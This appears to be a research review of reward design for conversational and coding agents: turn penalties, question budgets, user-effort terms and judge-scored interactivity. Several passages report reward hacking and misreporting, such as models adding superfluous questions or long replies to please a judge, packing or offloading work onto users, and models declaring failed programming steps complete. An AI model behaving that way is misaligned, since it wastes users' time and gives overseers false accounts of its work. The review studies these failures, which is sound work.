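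In the five domains where the success reward went up, the new policies also score higher on the old formula, so their gains in success outweigh any added turns. The laptop policy trained with a success reward of 47 scores 20 × 0.546 − 8.7, or about 2.2 points, while the one trained with 20 scores about 1.4. The standard reward therefore did not produce the best policy even under its own formula, at least within 4,000 training dialogues. A likely reason is that a small reward for success is harder to learn from when most calls fail. A badly chosen turn penalty can thus make the agent learn poorly as well as make it too impatient.

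The researchers in these experiments chose the balance by looking at success and length, without asking users what a turn was worth to them. The penalty of 1 in 47 therefore reflects what made the agent work well on laptops, not how much an extra turn annoyed anyone. Designers who apply turn penalties to language-model agents face the same choice.

### Charging for what the user has to read

A turn penalty is the same for a yes-or-no question as for a page of documentation. Eberhart and McMillan (2021), in *Dialogue Management for Interactive API Search*, tried to correct this in a system that helps programmers find the right function in a software library. The system could ask for a better query, suggest keywords, recommend one function or list six. It lost 1 point for each turn, another 0.3 for showing a list or moving to its next page, and another 0.5 for showing a function's complete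 documentation. The extra penalties did not apply if the user had asked for the material.

The researchers scored finished systems by these charges alone, but during training they also added 10 points for success, up to 5 points for moving the right function higher in the search results, and several penalties, including a 10-point deduction for ignoring a direct request. They compared the trained system with a conventional search tool that answered every new query with a list. In 1,000 simulated conversations per system, the trained system earned higher rewards and succeeded more often.

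Four professional programmers each did six tasks with one of the systems. The trained system had the better average reward, −12.01 compared with −16.69, but people found and recognized the right function in only 58% of its conversations, compared with 75% for the search tool. With so few conversations, a couple of different outcomes would have erased the difference in success rates. Eberhart and McMillan suggest that the search tool succeeded by brute force, since it could show up to 150 functions in 25 turns. Those lists took effort to read, but they also gave a person many chances to notice the right name. The reward did not include this benefit because it had no term for success.

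The sizes of the charges matter too. The charge was 1.3 points for a list of six functions and 1 point for a single recommendation. The designers chose this difference without timing how long people took to read either. Material the user requested was exempt from the surcharge, and the interface had buttons for commands such as "List results", so an agent could in principle avoid the surcharge by leading the user to click one.

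### Rewarding estimated satisfaction

Another way to price a tiresome conversation is to estimate how satisfied the user is. Ultes and others proposed this as the main part of the reward in 2017, and Ultes (2019), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, developed it further. The measure is "interaction quality", a rating from 1 (extremely unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied) that experts give to recorded conversations. Expert ratings vary less than those of users themselves. The reward is:

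R = 5 · (iq − 1) − T

Here iq is the estimated rating at the end of the conversation. The top rating earns 20 points, which keeps the reward on roughly the same scale as the standard one. The turn penalty remains, and each one-step increase in the rating offsets the penalty for five turns.

Ultes trained a neural network to estimate the rating from 200 calls to a real bus-information line, in which three experts had rated 4,885 turns. The network's inputs included the speech recognizer's confidence, whether the system had repeated its question, and whether it was asking, stating or confirming something. The method's main attraction is that it does not need the caller's goal as an input. A program can normally check success only if it is given the goal in advance, and real users may not want to answer a question about it after every call.

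On calls outside its training data, the network gave the exact rating 54% of the time, averaged over the five ratings, and was within one point 94% of the time. An older estimator scored 44% and 86%, and human raters reach 69% on the exact rating. A one-point error changes the reward by as much as five turns do, though Ultes regards the effect as small. Random errors would average out over many conversations, but a consistent error would teach the agent to do whatever the network overrates.

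Ultes then used the network to train policies in five other domains, including hotels and laptops. Compared with the standard reward, the new one led to higher estimated satisfaction, similar success rates and better resistance to speech errors. The similar success rates are the most impressive result, because the new reward never checked for success. This suggests that in such tasks a smooth conversation usually gets the user what they want. The gain in satisfaction is weaker evidence, because the callers were simulated and had no real satisfaction to measure, and the scores came from the same kind of estimator that had supplied the reward.

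A reward that ignores the goal can also score a failed conversation above a successful one. Suppose an eight-turn conversation runs smoothly but ends with the wrong hotel, and the network rates it 4. It earns 15 − 8 = 7 points. Another eight-turn conversation finds the right hotel after some awkward repetition and is rated 2, so it earns 5 − 8 = −3. Under the standard reward, they would earn −8 and 12 respectively. A designer who worries about agents steering users toward easier tasks would want to keep checking whether the original goal was met, alongside estimating satisfaction.

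### Paying for each new request

Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, compared a turn penalty with a reward that encouraged the agent to ask questions. Their agent helped with tasks such as booking trains and finding hotels, and it learned by talking with a simulated user that was also learning. The first reward depended on success at the end of the conversation, minus a small amount for each turn. The second was positive on any turn in which the agent requested a detail it had not requested before, provided a suitable result, or correctly answered everything the user had asked. It was negative on all other turns.

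Rewards for each turn were meant to show the agent which turns had helped, which a single score at the end cannot do. They worked about as well as a simpler reward for final success. When both the agent and the simulated user learned, the success rate was 73.0% with rewards for each turn and 71.6% with the final reward. When only the agent learned, the rates were 70.3% and 70.7%. Before reinforcement learning, the rate was 58.0%.

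The agent earns the reward for asking even when the answer is useless. In the hotel example, a question about parking would earn it even if the user was arriving by plane, because the agent had not asked about parking yet. A question about price would earn it even after the user had mentioned the 180-euro limit, because the rule depends on what the agent has requested, not on what the user has said. And because the reward comes once per turn, asking for the nights, the price and the distance in three separate messages earns three times as much as asking for them all at once. Under a turn penalty, the agent would lose points for each of these choices.

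The simulated user earned a positive reward for answering a request correctly, so every needless question could benefit both sides. A real user would have to answer those questions without receiving the reward.

The trained agent does not seem to have padded its conversations badly. When 14 people compared conversations from before and after reinforcement learning, they judged the later ones more natural, fluent and efficient 79% of the time. The agent had started by imitating conversations between people, who seldom ask pointless questions, and longer training might have weakened that habit. Even the safer rule in UserRL's TravelGym, which rewards the agent only for uncovering preferences the user really has, rewards questions about details that do not affect the booking, so some later designs try to reward the agent for how much an answer helps.

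## Does a fixed price per question work for language-model agents?

The simplest way to make a language-model agent economical with its user's time is to keep the old turn penalty and charge the agent for each action that involves the user. Yao and colleagues write the aim of training as the highest average value of:

R(τ) − w · U(τ)

Here R(τ) is task performance, as before, and w is the penalty for each action counted in U(τ). When R(τ) is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a question increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than w.

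The hotel agent succeeded 80%, 90%, 94% and 95% of the time with zero, one, two and three questions, respectively. If it cannot do better with the same number of questions, these four points form its Pareto frontier, along which more success always takes more questions. The price per question, w, determines which point the agent chooses. When w is above 0.10, the agent asks nothing. Between 0.04 and 0.10 it asks about the nights, between 0.01 and 0.04 it also asks about the hotel price, and below 0.01 it asks all three questions.

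Changing w does not move the frontier. To succeed 94% of the time with one question, the agent would have to learn something new, such as how to find the user's usual price limit in past bookings. Training can also stop short of the frontier, and trying several values of w then only gives the designer a choice among bad policies.

### Setting a budget and letting the price adjust

Choosing w means deciding what an interruption is worth in chances of success. Many designers would find it easier to say how many questions a user will put up with. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, trained a coding agent this way. The agent maximizes success subject to a limit d on the average number of questions per episode, and the training program finds the price. After each batch of 32 episodes, it updates the price λ:

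λ ← λ + 0.1 · (average number of questions − d)

With a budget of 0.75 questions per request, a batch that averages 1.25 raises the price per question by 0.05, and one that averages 0.55 lowers it by 0.02. The price cannot fall below zero, but it soon reaches zero if the agent stays well within its budget. Because the limit applies to the average, the agent can ask three questions about one unclear request and none about the next three.

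The tasks were short programming problems with descriptions that were ambiguous, contradictory or cut off. A simulated user held the full description and answered the agent's questions about it. It counted each question separately, so three questions in one message still counted as three. The reward was the share of hidden tests that the agent's program passed. Rajput and Vogelstein trained a model with 7 billion parameters at seven budgets, training twice at three of them, and tested the resulting models on 417 problems.

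| Budget (questions per problem) | Questions asked | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.78 and 0.72 | 76.1% and 74.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.86 and 1.07 | 77.8% and 76.4% |

In both runs, the agent with a budget of 0.75 passed more tests than the untrained model and asked fewer questions. The agents with tighter budgets of 0 and 0.25 did worse than the untrained model, and the agent with a budget of 0.25 still asked 0.42 questions per problem in the test.

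The price probably explains little of the improvement in the programs. With budgets of 1.5 and 2, it stayed at zero throughout training, and the agents still beat the untrained model. Part of the gain came from better coding, since with a budget of 1.0 the share of tests passed rose from 73.7% to 81.1% even on problems where the agent asked nothing. The adjustable price lets a designer control the number of questions without trying one value of w after another.

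The agent also has to learn from the success reward which questions to ask. One problem description broke off after "You need to return the sum of squared". The untrained model asked what to do if the list was empty, got no useful answer and failed. An agent with a budget of 1.0, where each question counted as 1, asked what the task was and learned that it had to round each number up before squaring it.

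### Limits for a single episode

A budget can also apply to each episode separately. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) compared ways of enforcing such limits in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. Their budgets covered steps, text or calls to other programs, not questions to users, but the designs would work for questions too. The agent reads its total and remaining budget at every turn, so one agent could serve both patient and impatient users.

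In one design, an attempt that goes over budget earns nothing, even if it succeeds. In a harsher design it earns −1, less than the agent would get for failing within the budget. Agents trained with the harsher design generally kept to their budgets best, but their success rate within the budget was on average 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for the milder design. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsher penalty made agents hesitant near the limit. Stopping every attempt at the limit widened the gap to 7.6 points, perhaps because those agents never saw the consequences of going over. The smallest gap, 2.9 points, came from combining a learned penalty for going over with a penalty that grew with the excess.

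If the budget applied to questions, the harsher design would teach an agent to book the wrong hotel rather than ask a fourth question, even though most users would prefer to answer it.

When limited to ten steps, several agents also made more program calls per step, about 1.9 compared with 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32 steps. That is efficient when a program answers, but an agent limited to three messages to a person could likewise pack several questions into each one. This is a good reason to count questions instead of messages, as Rajput and Vogelstein do.

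### When the right price changes

Some designs vary the penalty for asking a question within a conversation. *Ask or Answer* (2026), which trains an agent to respond to people with false beliefs about health, increases the penalty with the number of questions the agent has already asked, so the agent must expect more benefit from a later question than from an earlier one. This fits the common experience that a tenth question is more annoying than a first, but a rising penalty also disadvantages users with complicated requests most.

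How disruptive an interruption is also depends on what else needs the user's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person overseeing several agents. One agent might need to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, while another needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Each agent can search old records for the answer, ask the person, or get on with work that doesn't depend on it. An agent with other work to do can gain by asking early, because the person may reply while it is busy. But answering one agent delays the person's answers to the others.

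Wang and colleagues prove that no rule can always be optimal if it scores each agent's question separately, which rules out any single w as the best policy for a person with several agents. Their own policy, which estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other, reduced total costs by an average of 18–31% in 864 simulated cases compared with three standard rules for when to ask. Their model assumes that the system knows how likely each search is to succeed and that the person always answers correctly, so the reduction could be smaller in practice.

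### Three prices that did not improve the trade-off

Yao and colleagues tried the plain formula on three of the UserRL gyms before developing their own method, Behavioral Agentic Optimization (BAO). In Function-Gym, the agent has to work out a hidden formula with four inputs. It can try inputs and see the results, then submit a prediction for a test case. A correct prediction earns 1 and ends the episode, while a wrong one earns 0 and lets the agent continue, for up to 15 turns. Telepathy-Gym is the guessing game, played with yes-or-no questions, and in Turtle-Gym the agent asks similar questions to uncover the twist behind a short story. U(τ) here counts only submitted answers.

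The researchers trained agents with three increasing values of w. A higher price could reduce user involvement, but it could also reduce success because the agents explored less. None of the three prices improved the trade-off, though three is a small number to test. Some loss of success is expected at a higher price, but the agents often settled on worse trade-offs than they could have reached, which is a more serious problem.

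Yao and colleagues blame the sparse reward. A single reward for a correct answer gives the agent little guidance on how to use what it found out earlier or plan its next moves, and a price on user involvement adds no guidance on either.

GRPO's arithmetic suggests how a price could make this worse. Suppose an agent fails all eight attempts at a problem, and it involved the user once in four of them and three times in the other four. With no price, every attempt has the same reward, so the agent learns nothing. With a w of 0.05, the rewards are −0.05 and −0.15. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which turns these rewards into +1 and −1. The agent therefore learns to involve the user less on a problem it has not yet learned to solve.

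Reducing the penalty does not help in this case. If w is 0.001, the rewards are −0.001 and −0.003, and the values are again +1 and −1. Groups like this would be common early in training on a hard task. An untrained model with 8 billion parameters solved about 5% of Function-Gym problems, and at that rate roughly two-thirds of groups of eight would contain no success. Lamb and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that omits the division, so a small penalty has only a small effect.

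### What BAO does instead

BAO sets w to zero and tries to teach the missing skills directly. The agent first learns from example conversations written by a stronger model, GPT-4o. In these examples, the agent tracks its hypotheses, revises them when new evidence contradicts them, avoids repeating questions, and plans around its remaining turns. The agent is then trained with reinforcement learning, which includes two penalties.

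One penalty subtracts 0.002 when the agent involves the user on two turns in a row, so it applies only to submissions that follow another submission with no investigation in between. An agent that alternates between trying an input and submitting a guess avoids the penalty, even though the user has to check a guess every other turn.

The other penalty applies when the agent fails and its attempt ends early, for example because it used up its text allowance on reasoning. If the attempt could have lasted T turns but lasted only T′, the agent loses 0.01 · (T − T′)/T′ on each turn it took, which adds up to 0.01 for every unused turn. This penalty discourages ending early, whereas the turn penalties on telephone systems could make it worthwhile to give up on a difficult caller.

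The comparison agents were trained with Qian and colleagues' UserRL method, using the best of its published settings for each task. On Function-Gym, that method discounts later rewards but does not penalize submitting an answer more than trying an input. In one example, the UserRL agent tried a few inputs, submitted a wrong answer, then kept guessing until it ran out of turns. The BAO agent tried new inputs after its early failures and found the formula.

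The table gives the Function-Gym results for models with 4 billion parameters. The score is the share of problems solved, and the user-involvement rate is the share of the agent's moves that were submissions.

| Training | Score | Solved on first submission | User-involvement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserRL | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| BAO | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| BAO without its penalties | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
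| BAO without its special examples | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The version without penalties had the highest score but relied on the user as heavily as UserRL did. A designer who looked only at success would choose it, yet it solved only two more of the 78 test problems than the full method did (56 against 54) and involved the user much more.

The last row shows what the penalties did without the new skills. The agent involved the user less than UserRL's agent but also solved slightly fewer problems, which is roughly what one would expect from penalizing questions alone. The examples seem to have improved the trade-off between involving the user and solving problems, and the penalties then determined where on that trade-off the agent ended up.

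Raising the submission penalty from 0.0005 to 0.005 reduced the user-involvement rate from 0.24 to 0.21 and the score from 0.73 to 0.67. The smallest penalty gave a slightly better score than no penalty, with much less user involvement.

In the other two gyms, removing the penalties worsened both measures. In Telepathy-Gym, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.56 and the user-involvement rate rose from 0.19 to 0.53. In Turtle-Gym, where long answers could confuse the language model that judged them, the score fell from 0.11 to 0.08 and the rate rose from 0.29 to 0.87.

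These rates can mislead, because an agent can lower its rate by making more moves, without submitting fewer answers. Three submissions in eight moves give a rate of 0.38, and three in fourteen give 0.21. The extra moves burden no one in Function-Gym, where a program returns the outputs, but in Telepathy-Gym they are questions that a person would have to answer in real use.

A more capable model can also achieve a better trade-off without BAO, because its early answers are more often right and it needs less checking. GPT-5 solved 74% of the Function-Gym problems with a user-involvement rate of 0.14. It did better than the BAO agent on both measures, although Yao and colleagues had not trained it on these gyms.

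### Valuing a reply by the conversation that follows

A question rarely looks useful at the moment the agent asks it. If a user makes a vague request for a program, a reply that guesses the details and supplies some code looks more helpful than one that asks about them. In *COLLABLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) therefore judge each possible reply by the conversations that follow it. The training program continues the conversation from each reply three times, with a simulated user and for up to two more turns, and values the reply by the average score of the resulting conversations. A question thus gets credit if it leads to a better program two turns later.

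Each conversation's score is:

success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + interactivity

The success term compares the final document, program or answer with a reference. The middle term penalizes each token (a word or part of a word) that the user reads or writes, so a long question is penalized more than a short one. The penalty λ is 0.0005 per token for programming and mathematics, and 0.0001 for documents. The total penalty cannot exceed 1, so in a programming conversation, tokens beyond the first 2,000 add nothing to it. Another language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

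One test request asked for a program to split a text file into words. The untrained model, Llama-3.1-8B, removed punctuation and common words without being told to, and its final program failed. The trained model, CollabLLM, first asked which method of splitting the user wanted and how to handle errors, then wrote a program that passed every test. A reward for immediate helpfulness gave the untrained model's reply a higher score than CollabLLM's questions. A reward for immediate success gave both replies zero, because the untrained model's program was wrong and CollabLLM had not written one yet. When the reward took the next two turns into account, the questions scored clearly higher.

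On the programming tasks, the best-performing version of CollabLLM passed 14.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the untrained model and 11.0% for the untrained model when instructed to ask clarifying questions. Its conversations were also shorter than in either of the other two cases.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. People using CollabLLM also took 15.6% less time than those using the model told to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. This is some of the best evidence that a trained agent can ask more questions and still save people effort, because the study measured time as well as the number of questions. However, everyone had to complete at least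 eight exchanges, so we can't tell whether CollabLLM would let people finish in fewer. One participant complained that it asked for information they had already given.

### Questions that please the judge

CollabLLM's interactivity score could reward needless questions. The judge's instructions reserve the top grade for an assistant that is very engaging and "asks all relevant questions", and rate one that asks few relevant questions as low in interactivity. They do not mention a penalty for asking when the request is already clear. If the three grades correspond to 0, 0.5 and 1, moving up one grade offsets 1,000 tokens of extra text in a programming task and 5,000 in a document, which is enough for many questions.

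In a test on reading-comprehension questions, CollabLLM asked more needless questions than the untrained model. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the untrained model, but also on 27.7% of unambiguous ones, compared with 9.6%. Wu and colleagues describe its 72.3% accuracy on unambiguous questions as high, and it did become better on average at telling the two kinds apart. But if most of a user's requests are clear, the extra needless questions could outnumber the useful ones.

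Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman's *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) provides direct evidence that a model can learn to ask unnecessary questions from a judge's scores. They trained a small model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. Another small model scored each prediction on how closely it matched the meaning of the person's real reply and how much of its information it included. The scores rose steadily during training, but people who compared the trained model's replies with real ones never preferred the model's. The model raised its scores partly by using very long replies, repeated affirmations and "superfluous clarifying questions".

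The judge was not instructed to reward questions or interactivity, so a judge can encourage pointless questions even when it has a different purpose. The researchers tried filtering out some of the tricks and adding a reward based on length, but the model learned others. This matters for CollabLLM, which relies mainly on a length penalty to prevent too much talk. The tricks worked less well on a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, but that model was too expensive to use in training. Gandhi and colleagues do not report how often the superfluous questions occurred. Their model was also playing a person in a conversation, not helping a user with a task.

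Some judges reward questions more explicitly. In *SpeakRL* (2025), a judge gives 1 for a high-quality clarifying question and 0 for a poor one or none at all. An agent that rightly acts on a clear request without asking anything therefore gets the same score from the judge as one that asks a bad question. The judge assesses whether a question is relevant, precise and specific, but not whether the answer would change what the agent does. "Would you prefer a room on a higher floor?" could meet all three criteria even if the agent would book the same room whatever the answer.

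Another possible cause of CollabLLM's needless questions is its simulated users, who were told to begin with vague or incomplete requests. The model therefore had little practice with clear requests, and asking usually helped. Wu and colleagues varied how far ahead the reward looked, but they did not test removing only the interactivity score. Training one version with that score and one without, then giving both a mixture of clear and vague requests, would separate the judge's effect from the vague users' effect.

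## How does work shift to the user without showing in the number of questions?

A fixed penalty per question doesn't account for how much effort each answer takes. In the hotel example, the agent could ask whether the user arrives on Tuesday, whether 180 euros is the limit, and whether a ten-minute walk is acceptable. At ten seconds per answer, these questions take the user half a minute. The agent could also send a list of ten hotels and ask which one the user prefers. If the user spends two minutes on each hotel, this single question takes twenty minutes. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the agent loses 0.15 for the three quick questions but only 0.05 for the slow one, so the penalty can favour shifting effort to the user.

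*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested how well the number of questions matches people's sense of burden by having annotators compare pairs of conversations. When one conversation had more questions, annotators judged its questions more burdensome in 90.8% of answers, but judged the conversation more tiring overall in only 62.5%. When both had the same number, a score for whether the questions were worth asking matched annotators' judgements of which was more tiring overall 73.6% of the time. The number of words in the questions matched them 56.7% of the time, little better than chance. Pointless questions seem to bother people more than long ones. But the annotators didn't have to do the work themselves, so their ratings may understate the burden of questions that require the user to look things up.

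### Five ways to leave work to the user

The table shows how the hotel agent could shift effort while asking few questions or none.

| What the agent does | What the user receives | Questions | Work left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for research | "Which of these ten hotels is closest to the venue?" | 1 | Looking up ten addresses |
| Packs questions together | One message asking for dates, budget, walking limit, bed type and loyalty cards | 5, in 1 message | Writing five answers |
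| Hands over a guess | "I assumed Tuesday to Friday. Please check the details." | 0 | Checking every detail |
| Describes unfinished work as next steps | "I found a hotel. Next, book the room on its website." | 0 | Making the booking |
| Delivers a wrong result | "Your room is booked," for the wrong nights | 0 | Noticing, cancelling and rebooking |

Rajput and Vogelstein count each question separately, which deals with messages that contain several questions, but a request to research ten hotels still counts as one. Yao and colleagues count submitted answers as user involvement, which penalizes an agent for handing guesses to the user.

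*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) counts the user's corrections as well as the agent's questions. Its method, REVOIR, decides whether to ask by comparing the value of an answer with the effort of getting it. In one test, the user decided when the conversation was over and so had a chance to correct mistakes. REVOIR then asked fewer questions, and the total of questions and corrections also fell, while both numbers rose with every other method. Leaving mistakes for the user to correct can therefore save effort overall, at least when a correction is as quick as an answer. Changing a date is quick before the agent books the room, but may not be afterwards.

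The last two rows of the table are common in programming. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine leading models 69 long programming tasks. Each task was a chain of 5 to 15 requests that built on the model's own earlier code, with two to four hours for each request. In 52% of the failed steps, the model reported the work as complete. In another 26%, it named failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. A developer would have to find the fault in the first case and finish the job in the second. The benchmark tested finished models and did not trace the behaviour to their training rewards.

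A success-only reward gives the agent 0 both for making a wrong booking and for admitting that it could not book a room, although the admission is much easier for the user to deal with.

### Pricing a question by the work it causes

An effort term is any part of a reward that penalizes the agent for user effort. Sun and colleagues designed one that depends on how hard each question is to answer. In their environment, UserVille, the agent receives a vague request and the simulated user knows the precise version. They call their training method PPP, for productivity, proactivity and personalization.

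The simulator assigns each question to one of three effort classes:

| Effort class | When it applies | Hotel example | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The precise request contains the answer | "Which nights do you need?" | +0.05 in total if all questions are low-effort |
| Medium | The user thinks about it, then replies "I don't know" | "Would you prefer a room on a higher floor?" | −0.1 for each question |
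| High | The user would have to look something up or investigate | "Which of these ten hotels is within ten minutes' walk?" | −0.5 for each question |

For programming tasks, a high-effort question might require the user to read documentation or explore the code. The reward therefore penalizes questions that have no useful answer and questions that give the user work the agent should do itself, but not questions that reveal what the user wants and hasn't stated.

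The complete reward has three parts:

R = R_Prod + R_Proact + R_Pers

R_Prod rewards success at the task, and R_Proact is the effort term. R_Pers adds 0.05 if the agent respects the user's preference about questions and subtracts a penalty if it doesn't. Sun and colleagues wrote 20 such preferences. For example, one user wants short questions, another answers only at the start, and a third wants no questions. The researchers trained the agent on 12 preferences and held out the other 8, including one for a user who speaks only Italian, to test whether it could adapt to new ones.

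The researchers trained the model Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct for 200 steps with a variant of GRPO, in which the model made eight attempts at each task. GPT-5-Nano played the user, and 12 of every 13 training requests were vague. The tasks were either code localization, where the agent reads a bug report and names the functions that need changing, or deep research, where it searches a collection of documents to answer a difficult question.

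They tested localization on 488 problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults, and tested research on 100 questions. They scored localization by F1, which falls when the agent misses a function or names a wrong one, and research by the share of correct answers.

The interaction score is the share of episodes that were low-effort for the user. An episode doesn't count as low-effort if the agent asks even one medium- or high-effort question. It also doesn't count if the agent asks nothing about a vague request and gets the solution wrong, because the user then has to find and fix the mistake.

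### Removing the effort term

Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the agent with parts of the reward removed. All the scores below are for vague requests.

| Reward used in training | Code: task | Code: interaction | Code: preferences | Research: task | Research: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 37.6 |
| Success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 39.6 |
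| Success and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 | 23.0 | 44.8 |
| Success and effort | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 | 26.6 | 47.4 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 47.7 |

On code localization, the agent trained for success alone and the agent trained with the full reward had almost the same task score, 56.8 and 56.3, but their interaction scores were 42.5 and 75.6. A developer who looked only at task scores would have had no reason to prefer the second agent. GPT-5 had a similar task score, 55.8, but an interaction score of only 36.6.

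That comparison changes two parts of the reward at once. The third and fifth rows differ only in the effort term, which doubled the interaction score on localization from 37.8 to 75.6. On research, the term raised the score by only 2.9 points, and more than half the episodes still failed the test for low effort.

During training with the full reward, the agent went from asking 0.5 questions per episode to 1.2, and most of the added questions were low-effort. Medium-effort questions became more common, then rarer, while high-effort ones remained negligible. Without the effort term, medium- and high-effort questions both became more common. In a separate test of the reward's settings, the agent averaged 4.65 questions without the penalties and 1.10 with the penalties and the bonus.

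On vague localization requests, the share of episodes with at least one question rose from 50% to 100%, so the effort term did not teach the agent to stop asking questions. The agent still rarely asked when the request was precise.

Sun and colleagues suggest that an agent without the effort term asks many poor questions instead of addressing what is blocking it, which can hurt its work. This fits the third row, where the task score fell to 53.4. But the agent trained on success alone also lacked the effort term, and it had the highest task score on localization. The effort term clearly improved the questions, but these results do not establish that it improved the agent's work on the task.

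Some of the preferences also conflict with keeping user effort low. One simulated user's preference requires at least three questions and subtracts a full point for each one missing. An agent that runs out of useful questions before the third must ask useless ones to avoid the penalty. Such conflicts may explain why the interaction score was higher without the preference term (87.2) than with it (75.6).

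The interaction score can also miss work left to the user. A wrong solution counts as high-effort only if the agent asked nothing. If the agent asks one easy question first, the same wrong solution can count as low-effort, even though the user has the same mistake to fix. The fully trained agent asked something on every vague localization request, so part of its improvement could come from this rule. For a wrong solution, the reward itself withholds the reward for success but adds no penalty for the user's repair work, because its effort penalties apply only to questions.

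### How clipping changes the penalties

Sun and colleagues clip the reward to between 0 and 1 before using it in training, so totals below 0 become 0 and totals above 1 become 1. The table shows the effect on episodes where the task reward is 1 or 0, leaving out the preference term.

| Questions in the episode | Success, before clipping | Success, after | Failure, before clipping | Failure, after |
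|---|---|---|---|---|
| One low-effort | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One medium-effort | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0 |
| One high-effort | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Three high-effort | −0.50 | 0 | −1.50 | 0 |

On a failed run, the first medium-effort question reduces the agent's reward by at most the 0.05 bonus, and later questions don't reduce it further. An agent that fails after sending the user to investigate three things gets the same reward as one that fails after a single pointless question, even though the first agent's user has lost far more time.

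Clipping also makes high-effort questions more attractive on difficult tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p if it doesn't ask, and with probability p′ after a high-effort question. Ignoring the small bonus, its expected reward is p without the question and 0.5 · p′ with it, so asking raises the expected reward if p′ is more than twice p. Without clipping, the expected reward after asking would be p′ − 0.5, so p′ would have to exceed p by more than 0.5. An agent with a 10% chance of success would therefore ask if the answer raised its chance above 20%, compared with 60% without clipping. For an agent that starts with a 40% chance, the thresholds are 80% and 90%.

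However, clipping is safer than a fixed penalty for questions when all eight attempts at a task fail. If clipping sets every reward to 0, the agent learns nothing from that group, whereas a fixed penalty could train it not to ask.

The paper's formula, if taken literally, can also reinforce failed attempts, because it clips each attempt's own reward but subtracts the average of the unclipped rewards. Suppose all eight attempts fail, four after one medium-effort question and four after one high-effort question. The unclipped rewards are −0.1 and −0.5, with an average of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Each clipped reward is 0, so each attempt gets a value of (0 + 0.3) / 0.2, or +1.5, and training would reinforce all eight, including the ones with high-effort questions. This may just be loose notation, since a program that clips the rewards before averaging them avoids the problem, but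 it is worth checking the order before reusing the method.

An agent may also reduce its penalty by putting several questions in one query, which UserVille allows, because the reward applies the penalty per query. If the simulator labels the whole query once, five pointless questions lower the reward by 0.1 when asked together and by 0.5 when asked separately.

### When people answer the questions

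In training, GPT-5-Nano assigns the effort labels, based mainly on whether the answer is in the precise request. This is a rough guide to how much work a person would need to do. A real traveller may know their loyalty number by heart even though no written request mentions it, or may need ten minutes to find the conference dates in an old email.

The labels also depend on which model assigns them. When Sun and colleagues replaced the simulator with four other models, the same trained agent's task score on localization stayed between 54.7 and 58.1, but its interaction score ranged from 74.9 to 89.5.

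No people took part in the training or the tests above, but the researchers later had 33 people with programming experience work on SWE-Bench problems with the PPP agent, its starting model or GPT-5, without knowing which they had. Each agent handled 100 problems. Participants gave the PPP agent an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the starting model and 3.79 for GPT-5. The PPP agent asked questions in 98% of cases, and participants considered the number of questions about right in 79%.

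However, the PPP agent asked these people more high-effort and more low-effort questions than the other two agents did. In training, the simulator had labelled almost none of the agent's questions high-effort. Sun and colleagues attribute the extra burden partly to a difference between the simulator's estimates of effort and real people's. The participants could see the full problem description and the correct fix, which an ordinary user would not have. Some still complained of excessive or generic questions, and of an agent that kept repeating itself when they could not supply a detail. The study measured participants' satisfaction but not the time they spent, so it cannot show whether the agent saved them work.

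The training may also have slightly reduced success when requests were already clear. Sun and colleagues trained the agent only to locate faulty functions, then tested it on the full job of fixing the code. On 100 problems with vague requests, success rose from 29% to about 36%, and the average number of questions rose from 0.1 to 1.8. On the original, precise requests, success fell from 55.8% to about 53.0%. With only 100 problems, chance could account for much of either change in success.

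### The time people spend checking and repairing

Questions may be a small part of the work an agent creates for its user. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, professionals reported taking an average of 404 minutes to do one of the 220 tasks. GPT-5 took roughly 4.5 minutes, but experts spent an estimated 109 minutes on average assessing a model's version, and they rated GPT-5's work better than a professional's only 39% of the time.

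Suppose a professional reviews the model's work once and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The professional is then 1.12 times as fast as someone working alone. With GPT-4o, an older model whose work won 12.5% of comparisons, the figure is 0.87, so using the model takes longer than working alone. The estimate is pessimistic in one way, because it assumes that the professional has to redo any unsatisfactory work from scratch.

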